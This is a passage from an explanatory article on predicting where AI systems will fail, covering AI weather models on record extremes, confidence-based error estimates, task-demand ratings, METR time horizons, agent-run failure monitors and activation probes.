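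Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same difficulty, but they retrained only FourCastNet. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the versions in operational use improved on physics-based forecasts in several respects. They compared more favorably with those forecasts near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. The two results are compatible, because the newer models' training data still included strong storms. But strong storms in general are no longer a good example of a failure in AI weather models.

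### Record heat and squared error

In a larger comparison, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) counted every time in 2020 that a place on land broke its monthly record from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring places during the same event. An earlier version appeared in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

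The researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all days, the AI models mostly had smaller errors, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in the training data.

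Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training data. In unprecedented weather, the AI models have to extrapolate beyond that data, whereas physical equations still apply. The three models each give a single forecast, but newer ones give a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. Zhang and colleagues thought the newer models would probably have similar difficulties because they learned from the same historical data.

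*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) derives the same failure from the training objective instead. Builders usually train single-forecast models to minimise the average squared error. Suppose a town's July record is 39°C, and tomorrow there is a 30% chance of 41°C and a 70% chance of 36°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 37.5°C, so a model trained this way would not forecast a record even if it had the exact probabilities. If the temperature reached 41°C, its forecast would be 3.5 degrees too low.

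HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it might forecast 41°C outright. It will look better than the AI model if we examine only the days on which a record occurred. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues also compared hits with false alarms after raising or lowering each model's forecasts by various amounts. HRES still did better, so the choice of days can't fully explain its advantage.

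The two derivations lead to the same predictions for single-forecast models, so those models are a poor test of which derivation is right. The predictions differ for models that forecast probabilities, because these have much the same training data but a different objective. Wessel and colleagues compared two such models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The ensemble runs a simulation 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. The table includes a version of the ensemble that they corrected statistically using its errors from 2018 and 2019.

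| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records above every forecast in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| Ensemble with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The AI models predicted records better than the physics-based ensemble at every forecast length, so contrary to expectation, they did not share the single-forecast models' disadvantage in this test. The physics-based ensemble's problem was that its simulations were too similar to one another, especially on the warm side. A fairly simple correction based on past errors removed most of the complete misses, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

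The comparison depends on what counts as a record. One of the two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contains 622,799 heat records and the other contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models did clearly better when Wessel and colleagues used the reconstruction on which the builders had fine-tuned them, but the results were mixed with the other. The AI models also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 7% to 19% in Brier score for records. Even so, 50% to 52% of the station records were above every AI forecast, while 62% to 63% were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble.

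These results cover one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues don't rule out that AI models have trouble going beyond their training data. A temperature that breaks the July record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model can have seen plenty of similar heat elsewhere. Sun and colleagues' copies, by contrast, were trained without strong tropical storms from any ocean. Wessel and colleagues suggest more experiments in which researchers remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the model. A model that forecasts probabilities might still fail such a test, even though it beats the physics-based ensemble on today's heat records.

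## How well do past scores and task ratings predict failure?

Sun and colleagues could test FourCastNet by retraining it without strong storms, but most people who depend on an AI system can't retrain it. They have its record of successes and failures, and perhaps descriptions of the tasks it has attempted. Several methods use this information to predict failures without a causal model of the task or the network.

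### What 3,000 successes show

Suppose a system gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)<sup>3000</sup>, which is about 5% when p is 0.1% and smaller when p is higher. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise that limit to about 0.16%. With no failures, the limit is about three divided by the number of trials, so showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million trials without a failure.

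Like Li and colleagues' limit on new failure modes, this one holds only if later cases come from the same population as the trials. The system must also stay the same, and the trials must be independent. A tester learns much less from ten questions, each reworded 300 times, than from 3,000 different questions.

The tester also can't tell from the limit which cases will fail. Two booking systems might each fail for 0.05% of customers, one at random and the other whenever a surname contains an apostrophe. Both would often pass the 3,000 trials, and the tester would report the same limit for both. If the airline then opened an office in Ireland, and 5% of its customers there had names like O'Brien, the second system would fail there a hundred times as often as before.

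### Confidence in place of correct answers

A classifier usually attaches a probability to each answer, and these probabilities are available even for new cases that nobody has labelled. Garg and colleagues, who proved that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift, also proposed a practical method that uses them. It is called Average Thresholded Confidence, and it has three steps:

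1. Run the classifier on held-out examples with known answers, and record its confidence in each answer it gives.
2. Find the confidence threshold at which the share of examples below it equals the classifier's error rate.
3. Run the classifier on the new cases. The share that falls below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

For example, suppose a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 held-out photographs wrong, and exactly 200 of its 1,000 answers have a confidence below 0.7. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 350 of 1,000 new photographs, the method estimates an accuracy of 65% on the new photographs.

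Some answers above the threshold will be wrong and some below it will be right. Step 2 sets the threshold so that these two groups are the same size on the held-out examples. The estimate for the new cases is accurate if the two groups are also the same size there, so the method implicitly assumes that the shift keeps them equal.

The assumption often holds fairly well. Garg and colleagues tested the method on several image and text datasets, with shifts such as degraded pictures, newly collected versions of old datasets and unfamiliar subgroups. They report estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

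*Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later compared methods on degraded versions of three image collections. Average Thresholded Confidence misestimated the classifier's error rate by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 9 to 13 points for averaging the classifier's confidence. Both methods often underestimated the error when the degradation was severe.

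Lu and colleagues' own method was off by only 2 to 3 points. It calculates the smallest total change that would turn the classifier's probabilities into definite answers in the same proportions as in the old setting. If the classifier gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the method assigns the image the first answer, that image adds 0.2 to the expected number of errors. The method therefore assumes that each answer is as common as before. This was true in their tests, which added effects such as fog and blur to the same kinds of picture, but it would not be true in a hospital where the share of sick patients falls from 50% to 10%.

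Confidence-based estimates are least useful when a system is confidently wrong. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% while an opponent was surrounding its ring of stones. Any method that treats high confidence as a sign of success would have predicted wins in those games.

### Accuracy on the line

Another approach is to predict a system's failures from the scores of other systems. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested many image classifiers on ordinary held-out data and on data from a different source, then plotted one score against the other. For many pairs of tests, the points lay close to a straight line after the researchers stretched the scales near 0% and 100%. The pattern held across different network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

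A forecaster can use such a line to predict how a new classifier will do in the second setting from its ordinary score alone. D'Amour and colleagues' results can serve as a rough illustration. Their ResNets scored 75.9% on ordinary photographs and 25.9% on ObjectNet's unusual scenes, while the larger BiT networks scored 86.2% and 52.0%. A straight line through these two points predicts that a classifier with an ordinary score of 81% will get about 39% on ObjectNet. (Two points always lie on a line, so a real forecast would need many more classifiers.)

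This method requires no theory of why unusual scenes are harder, but it does require test results from earlier classifiers in the new setting, so it can't predict how the first system used there will do. It also predicts only a score, and two classifiers with the same scores may fail on different pictures.

Nastl and Hardt also found that the models that did best in familiar groups did best in new ones. In cases like these, choosing the system with the best score on familiar groups is a good way to get the fewest failures in new ones.

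The linear relationship between ordinary scores and scores in a new setting does not always hold. Miller and colleagues themselves found weaker correlations for some kinds of image corruption and for a collection of tissue slides from different hospitals. In 2022 Teney, Lin and colleagues reported that the correlation was sometimes negative on real datasets, meaning that classifiers with better ordinary scores did worse in the new setting. They suggested that earlier studies may have missed such cases because of the models they selected.

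The previous section's experiments also contain exceptions. The two street-map networks did equally well on ordinary journeys but not on detours, and the copies of FourCastNet did about equally well on global weather but not on the strongest storms. In both cases the systems differed in what their training data covered, which an ordinary score may not show. A forecaster should therefore check that the new system was trained in much the same way as the old ones before relying on a line.

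### Rating what a question demands

A single score is even less useful for predicting success on a single question. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, solved 79.8% of the problems in a well-known mathematics test. Nobody can tell from that score which problems it is likely to get wrong, even if they can tell the easy problems from the very hard ones.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to fill this gap by rating every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of different fields. The last two are atypicality, meaning how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to answer it.

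Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to "5+". In one story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

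People could not have rated enough questions by hand, so Zhou and colleagues wrote detailed rating instructions and had the language model GPT-4o apply them. It rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing tests. Five people also rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with that consensus, with coefficients from 0.75 to 0.94 depending on the scale.

The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they used only the questions on which no other demand was rated higher, and fitted a curve to the model's success against that demand. The model's ability is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest model in the study, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

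An ability measured this way depends less on the choice of questions than an average score does. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the selected science questions right. If the test had contained 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, the model's score would have fallen below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level, and therefore its ability, would have stayed the same.

The 18 abilities make up a model's profile. Knowledge abilities depended mostly on the model's size. Models that work through a problem step by step were better at reasoning and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested the latter.

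### Four abilities and a causal claim

Zhou and colleagues illustrate how to use a profile with a system that has only four abilities and a question that makes four demands.

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The system exceeds the demand on three scales but falls two levels short on scale 2, so the forecast is that it will fail because that ability is too low. Raising the ability to 4 or lowering the demand to 2 would close the gap, but the system would still have only about an even chance on that scale, because the paper defines ability as the level of demand at which the system succeeds half the time. The example also assumes that a surplus on one scale can't make up for a shortage on another, although the system has three levels to spare on scale 3.

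Zhou and colleagues describe this as *causal* explanation and prediction. The claim would be true if the second demand made the system fail and lowering it would make the system succeed. To test this, one could write pairs of questions that differ in only one demand and see whether the model's success changes as its profile implies. The paper's main results instead come from questions that other people had already written, in which demands tend to rise together. For instance, ratings for forming new concepts correlated above 0.8 with some other ratings. If a model fails a question that rates high on several scales, that failure alone can't show which demand caused it.

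The paper's best forecasts come from assessors rather than from comparing profiles. Assessors are separate models trained to predict whether a language model will answer a given question correctly. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2026), Zhou and colleagues write that success could be predicted from abilities and demands, but that they built assessors instead. An assessor can use any association between the ratings and success, whether or not it is causal. Zhou and colleagues also report that six of the ratings predict success almost as well as all nineteen numbers. This is convenient for forecasting but makes it harder to argue that the forecasts depend on having identified the right causes.

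The ratings are not a causal model in either of the senses that matter here. They don't describe what produces the questions and their answers, or what happens inside the network. They describe roughly what a question would require of a person. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which uses human test results to recalibrate the levels, the original ones follow a rule of thumb:

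level = log<sub>B</sub>(√B / p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and B sets the size of a level. If B were 10, about 32% of people would succeed at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.03% at level 4.

Scales based on human difficulty are likely to miss failures that people find hard to imagine. Amateur Go players can see when a ring of stones is in danger, so the position would get a modest rating for spatial reasoning, yet KataGo lost the ring. A rating for atypicality might have helped, because rings are rare. It should also predict some of the failures McCoy and colleagues found, since a shift of 2 is a less common cipher than a shift of 13 but no harder for a person. But systems often answer rare questions correctly, so a high atypicality rating would not distinguish the ring from the many other unusual positions that KataGo handles well.

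### New tasks and new benchmarks

The ratings could still give good forecasts without a causal interpretation. Zhou and colleagues compared three kinds of assessor. One used only the 18 ratings and unguessability. Another used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the words in the question. The third was a Llama model with eight billion adjustable numbers, which they fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

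The hardest evaluation withheld whole benchmarks (the published tests that supplied the questions), so the assessor had to predict success on material unlike any in its training data. The table gives the average AUC-ROC, weighted towards the more accurate language models. The number in brackets is the calibration error, the typical gap in percentage points between predicted and actual success rates.

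| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and unguessability | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.75 (3.7) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.48 (11.4) |
| Text, with a fine-tuned model | 0.84 (4.3) | 0.79 (7.5) | 0.69 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, an assessor trained on the ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned model did, though its probabilities were closer to the truth. It ranked questions better than the fine-tuned model on new tasks, and by a wider margin on new benchmarks. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training an assessor for one language model took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model.

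The embeddings did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, possibly because of how the test works. Suppose an assessor has learned nothing useful about a withheld benchmark and predicts the average success rate of the others. That average is higher when the withheld benchmark is hard than when it is easy, so the assessor would give hard questions a slightly higher chance of success than easy ones.

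On new benchmarks, the ratings' lead over the fine-tuned assessor was smaller for reasoning models. The lead in AUC-ROC was between 0.006 and 0.044 for the six reasoning models and between 0.045 and 0.106 for the other nine models. For GPT-4o, the ratings scored 0.83 and the assessor scored 0.74. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, the scores were 0.710 and 0.704. The leading models of 2026 have more in common with o1 than with GPT-4o, so the average lead probably overstates how much the ratings would improve the ranking of questions for them. The ratings still gave much better probabilities for o1, with a calibration error of 1.5 points, compared with 9.5 for the assessor.

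Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models to a shortage of very hard questions. The best models succeeded fairly often even on questions at the top level, so the assessors had few examples of their failures. They propose extending the scales and adding harder questions. If their explanation is right, the ratings will need new questions each time models improve, and forecasts will be poorest for the newest systems until researchers have collected enough of their failures.

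Other researchers have begun to use the ratings. For example, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives them to assessors that estimate the risk of failure before a model writes its answer. A user could then send a risky question to a stronger model or a person.

### One rating, measured in minutes

The best-known forecast from task ratings uses a single rating, the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. METR, a research organisation, gives AI systems mostly software tasks and records how long human experts take on the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The system's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its fitted chance of success is 50%.

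The curve has two adjustable numbers, the horizon h and a steepness k. For a task that takes a person time t, it can be written as

chance of success ÷ chance of failure = (h / t)<sup>k</sup>

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put h at 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. If k were 1, GPT-5's odds of completing a one-hour task would be 214 to 60, a 78% chance.

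A user who wants to avoid failures needs a better than even chance of success. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h, the 50% horizon, divided by 4<sup>1/k</sup>. That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if k is 1, but only about a tenth if k is 0.6. A system with a flatter curve (a lower k) fails more often on tasks well below its 50% horizon. This can reverse a comparison between two systems, as an invented example shows.

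| | 50% horizon | Steepness k | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 hours | 0.6 | 24 minutes |
| System B | 2 hours | 1 | 30 minutes |

System A's 50% horizon is twice B's, but B can do slightly longer tasks at 80% reliability. The task length a system can handle at much higher reliability is harder to estimate. With a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and a k of 1, a 99% chance of success would require tasks of about three minutes. A forecast for tasks that short depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few failures at easy tasks, some of which may be unrelated to length.

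The horizon estimate also becomes uncertain once a system can do most of the tasks in the test. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model would start to fail. In May 2026, METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

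Time is a sensible single rating because longer tasks have more chances to go wrong. A system that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes all ten only about 60% of the time, if the errors are independent. But this effect of length is also why Zhou and colleagues kept volume separate from their other scales. Ten easy sums take ten times as long as one but require no more mathematical ability. METR's curve gives the same forecast for two one-hour tasks even if one is routine typing and the other needs an unusual idea.

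Lee points out that METR's tasks are also well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, people often depend on colleagues, change their goals along the way or disagree about whether a job was done well. A horizon measured on METR's tasks doesn't directly estimate how often a system fails on these messier tasks, even when they take a person just as long.

### Hard tasks or failing runs?

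METR's curve and Zhou and colleagues' ratings both give a forecast before the system starts. A multi-step agent also produces a record as it runs, including the commands it has run and the errors it has encountered. Several research groups have trained monitors on these records to predict whether a run will fail, often reporting an AUC-ROC between 0.85 and 0.94. If a monitor does identify failing runs, a user could stop them early and save the cost of finishing them.

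Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, suspected that these monitors were mostly recognising hard tasks. In their opening example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor could ignore the run and give every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% chance.

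Ten failed runs and ten successful ones make 100 pairs of a failure and a success. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18, both runs come from the same task and the predictor gives them equal scores, so each pair counts as half. It ranks the last pair incorrectly. Its AUC-ROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although it can't distinguish a failing run from a successful run of the same task.

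In real collections, with thousands of tasks, almost every pair is uninformative. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that more than 99.93% of pairs compared runs that differed in task or model. They therefore calculated a second score from only the pairs with the same task and model. The table gives both scores for about 80,000 runs by an agent using three versions of Llama 3. A turn is one step by the agent.

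| Information used | All pairs | Same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| How often other attempts failed | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The predictor in the bottom row used nothing from the run itself, yet it had by far the best score on all pairs. Among attempts at the same task, predictions from the first few turns were only slightly better than guessing. Later turns were more informative. The same rise appeared when only runs of at least ten turns were included, so it was not simply due to short runs dropping out of the comparison.

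Existing monitors gave similar results. EarlyEval scored up to 0.72 on all pairs before the agent had done anything, when it could only have been judging the task. After one step, versions of it scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on attempts at the same task. The researchers also rebuilt Automata, a monitor whose published test made predictions after a fixed fraction of each run. Setting that cutoff requires knowing when the run will end, and long runs fail more often in that collection. Replacing the fraction with a fixed number of turns reduced Automata's score from 0.63 to 0.57.

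Failures were also harder to spot in better models. In a collection with 17 models, the same-task score was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differed in many other ways, so this is only a correlation. It may be because weak agents fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work, while a strong agent's failed run looks much like a successful one until near the end.

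Difficulty forecasts can still be useful. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs to see how many of 500 programming tasks an agent could solve with two million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The agent solved 53 when it took the tasks in turn. It solved 162 when it favoured tasks with a high chance of success relative to the tokens they needed, judged partly from another model's record. With the agent's true success rates, the total would have been about 173. The forecasts worked well because tasks that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the other, with a correlation of 0.86 between their success rates. The replay also took each task's average token use from the complete records, which a user starting on new tasks wouldn't have.

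Zhou and colleagues' assessors are suited to the same kind of decision. An assessor reads only the question, so it predicts the same chance of success for every attempt at that question. Its AUC-ROC of 0.84 was calculated across questions from 20 benchmarks, so some of it may come from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones. Such an effect can be large: in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study, knowing only which hospital an X-ray came from gave an AUC-ROC of 0.86. A separate score for each benchmark would show how well the ratings rank similar questions.

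In replays on 250 held-out tasks, a strategy that only stopped runs early solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than one that chose tasks by difficulty. Adding a monitor to the difficulty-based strategy made no clear difference. To be worthwhile, the monitor would have needed a same-task score of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million, but the early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In another collection, even a perfect monitor led to no extra solved tasks with budgets of two to ten million tokens, and began to help only at 25 million.

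## Can a network's internal activity show where it will fail?

A forecaster with access to the network can record its internal activity while it works, whereas assessors read only the question and monitors read only what an agent has done so far. This record could expose a failure that looks like a success from outside. But people usually learn to interpret internal activity from cases they have already seen, so their interpretation, like the network itself, may fail in a new setting.

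### Activations before the answer

A language model is a stack of layers. For each word or part of a word, every layer produces a list of numbers, typically thousands, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. By the end of a question, before the model starts its answer, the activations reflect a lot of processing. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict some property, in this case whether the answer will be right.

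Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest possible probes. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model thousands of questions, and record one layer's activations at the end of each.
2. Let the model answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Average the activations for the questions it got right, and do the same for those it got wrong.
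4. For a new question, measure how far its activations lie along the line from the "wrong" average to the "right" average.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. The vector from the wrong average to the right one is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with activations (3, 2) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, 1), so its score is (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.1. The positive score puts the question on the "right" side. AUC-ROC can be computed from such scores even though they aren't probabilities, because it depends only on how they rank the questions.

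The researchers tried this on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each probe on general trivia and then tested it on other kinds of questions. For comparison, they trained assessors on embeddings of the question's text and asked each model how confident it was. The table gives the AUC-ROC, averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
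|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor was slightly better than the probe on trivia, but its performance dropped much more than the probe's on most of the new kinds of question. It may have learned which trivia topics are hard, and that helps little with cities or sums. The probe did well when trained on as few as 160 questions, and training on 2,560 was enough to match the result from all 48,540.

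The averages hide some exceptions. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence scored 0.913 on simple arithmetic, while the probe scored 0.835.

Some models occasionally said "I don't know", although the prompt urged them to answer. Their activations on these questions lay at the "wrong" end of the line, beyond those for ordinary mistakes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the probe measures something like confidence. If so, it will probably miss many confident errors, as other confidence-based methods do. The wrong answers with high scores often included birth years off by only one or a few years.

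### Word problems and longer reasoning

The trivia probe was almost useless on GSM8K, a collection of multi-step school mathematics problems. Probes trained on these problems classified about 66% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for those trained on trivia. The activations therefore contained some information that the trivia probe missed, although perhaps nothing inside a model settles, before it starts working, whether it will solve such a problem.

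Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also compared the directions they had learned from different sets of questions. Most of the directions from the smaller sets were nearly at right angles to one another, so moving along one hardly changes the score on another. The directions for cities and notable people were more alike, and both were closer to the one for trivia. The researchers conclude that some probes relied on features of a particular set of questions that happened to correlate with correct answers. Such a probe can score well on that set without detecting any general sign of a coming mistake.

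The six models solved only 11% to 44% of the word problems, which is surprisingly low given that a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 69% of them in a later study. The prompts may have led the six models to answer without working through the problems, so their results may not apply well to models that reason step by step.

That later study, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), trained probes directly on mathematics and programming. One of its models was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons. The researchers sampled five answers to each mathematics problem and counted the most common one as the model's answer. As they raised the setting from low to high, the share of problems the model solved in the MATH collection rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's average AUC-ROC over three tests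 fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

They conclude that more reasoning makes success harder to read from the activations beforehand. The results for each test give a less uniform picture. (The AMC, an American school competition, was not part of the average.)

| Test | Problems | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
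| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME, a harder competition. On the high setting the model failed only two of the 30 AIME problems, which gives only 56 pairs of a success and a failure, and the probe ranked 21 of them correctly. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, averaged 0.76 on the high setting, and the paper presents this as a sign that the information is still there in a more complex form. But the flexible probe did worse than the simple one on both MATH and GSM8K, so its higher average also depends on the same two AIME failures.

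The AMC result is better evidence for the paper's conclusion because it covers nearly 3,000 problems. One would expect this decline if what a model does after reading the question matters more when it reasons for longer. It is less clear why there was no decline on MATH.

The AMC problems also come with difficulty ratings based on how school students did. Probes recovered these ratings well (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) but recovered the model's own success rate less well (0.40 to 0.64). Models apparently represent human difficulty more clearly than their own. Even so, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did.

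Within mathematics, probes transferred better from MATH to GSM8K than from GSM8K to MATH. Averaged over the seven models and settings, probes trained on MATH scored 0.69 on GSM8K, compared with 0.71 for probes trained on GSM8K itself. Probes trained on GSM8K also scored 0.69 on MATH, but those trained on MATH scored 0.83 there. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on programming.

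For programming, the highest score was 0.91, for a small coding model that solved only 14% of the tasks. A simple method based on which words appeared in each task scored 0.86 for the same model, so much of the information the probe used from the activations was also available in the question. Such forecasts can still be useful. The researchers used probes to choose which of five models should attempt each MATH problem, and matched the accuracy of the most expensive model at about 70% lower cost.

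### A change of currency

Probes can also fail when the task stays the same and only its wording changes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether an item's price lay between two others. An ordinary probe at the end of the question had an AUC-ROC of 0.955. When the researchers changed the currency symbol, the model's accuracy fell only from 96% to 91%, but the probe's AUC-ROC fell to 0.627. In another task, the model had to find the one name that a sentence did not repeat. Rewording the question reduced the probe's AUC-ROC from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing.

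The researchers' remedy was to use only the activations that the network relies on to solve the task. For price ranges, earlier research had proposed the following mechanism:

- The network checks whether the item costs more than the lower price.
- It checks whether the item costs less than the upper price.
- It answers "yes" if both checks succeed.

To find where the network performs each check, the researchers took pairs of questions that it answered correctly and copied part of the activations from one run into the other. They then tested whether the answer changed as the mechanism predicts. A training procedure adjusted which part they copied to make the predictions hold as often as possible. The best locations were in layers 8 to 10 for the lower check and layers 11 and 12 for the upper one.

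They could then apply a method they call counterfactual simulation to an unfamiliar question. Suppose the question is whether an item at 7 pounds costs between 5 and 9 pounds, and the model answers "yes". If the model used its usual mechanism, both the lower and upper checks must have succeeded. To test the lower check, we take a familiar question that the model answered correctly, such as whether an item at 3 dollars costs between 4 and 8 dollars. The right answer is "no", because the item passes the upper check but fails the lower one. We copy the result of the lower check from the "pounds" run into the "dollars" run. If the model used its usual mechanism for the "pounds" question, both checks should now succeed and the answer should change to "yes".

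If the answer remains "no", the model's "yes" about the pounds probably didn't come from a working lower check, and that "yes" is more likely to be wrong. We can test the upper check the same way with an item at 9 dollars. We can then repeat this with many familiar questions and score the new answer by the share of copies that had the expected effect.

This method doesn't need correct answers to the unfamiliar questions or examples of the model's past mistakes. It does need an extra run for every copy, as well as the model's own answer, so it can only check an answer after the model has given it.

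Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with other methods on five tasks, changing each task in two ways. In every test, half of the model's answers were right and half were wrong. Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUC-ROC in eight of the ten comparisons. The table shows one change for each task. The confidence column gives the best result from several methods that use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

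| Task | What changed | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price in the range? | Currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which name is not repeated? | Chinese names replaced American ones | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Which country is the city in? | Sample cities all from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | An extra, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
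| Refusing to discuss Harry Potter | Wording of the request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The advantage over confidence was small on the exam questions and the refusals, where researchers knew only part of the mechanism. For the exam questions, they knew how the model picks one of the listed options. It does this the same way for law and algebra, so a test of that step can't show that the model has misunderstood the law.

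Part of the method's success comes from choosing which activations to examine. An ordinary probe scored 0.806 on the Chinese names when the researchers trained it on the activations that carry the solution, and 0.607 otherwise. But some activations that strongly affected the answer predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model easily computes these correctly even when it goes on to fail.

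These results are good evidence that a causal model of the system can improve predictions in unfamiliar settings. However, people proposed each mechanism from what they already knew about the task, rather than by studying the network alone, and for price ranges the mechanism is practically the task's definition. If the network had used a collection of partial rules, as language models do for arithmetic, there might have been no separate lower check to find. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this reliance on prior knowledge and hope that automated methods for proposing mechanisms will reduce it.

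They also chose changes that did not alter the correct rule. Suppose a shop decided that "between 4 and 8 dollars" should include 8 dollars. The network could carry out its usual checks perfectly and wrongly answer "no" for an item at 8 dollars. Counterfactual simulation would not detect this error, because it tests whether the network is using its old method, not whether that method is still correct.

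### Counting brackets or nesting them

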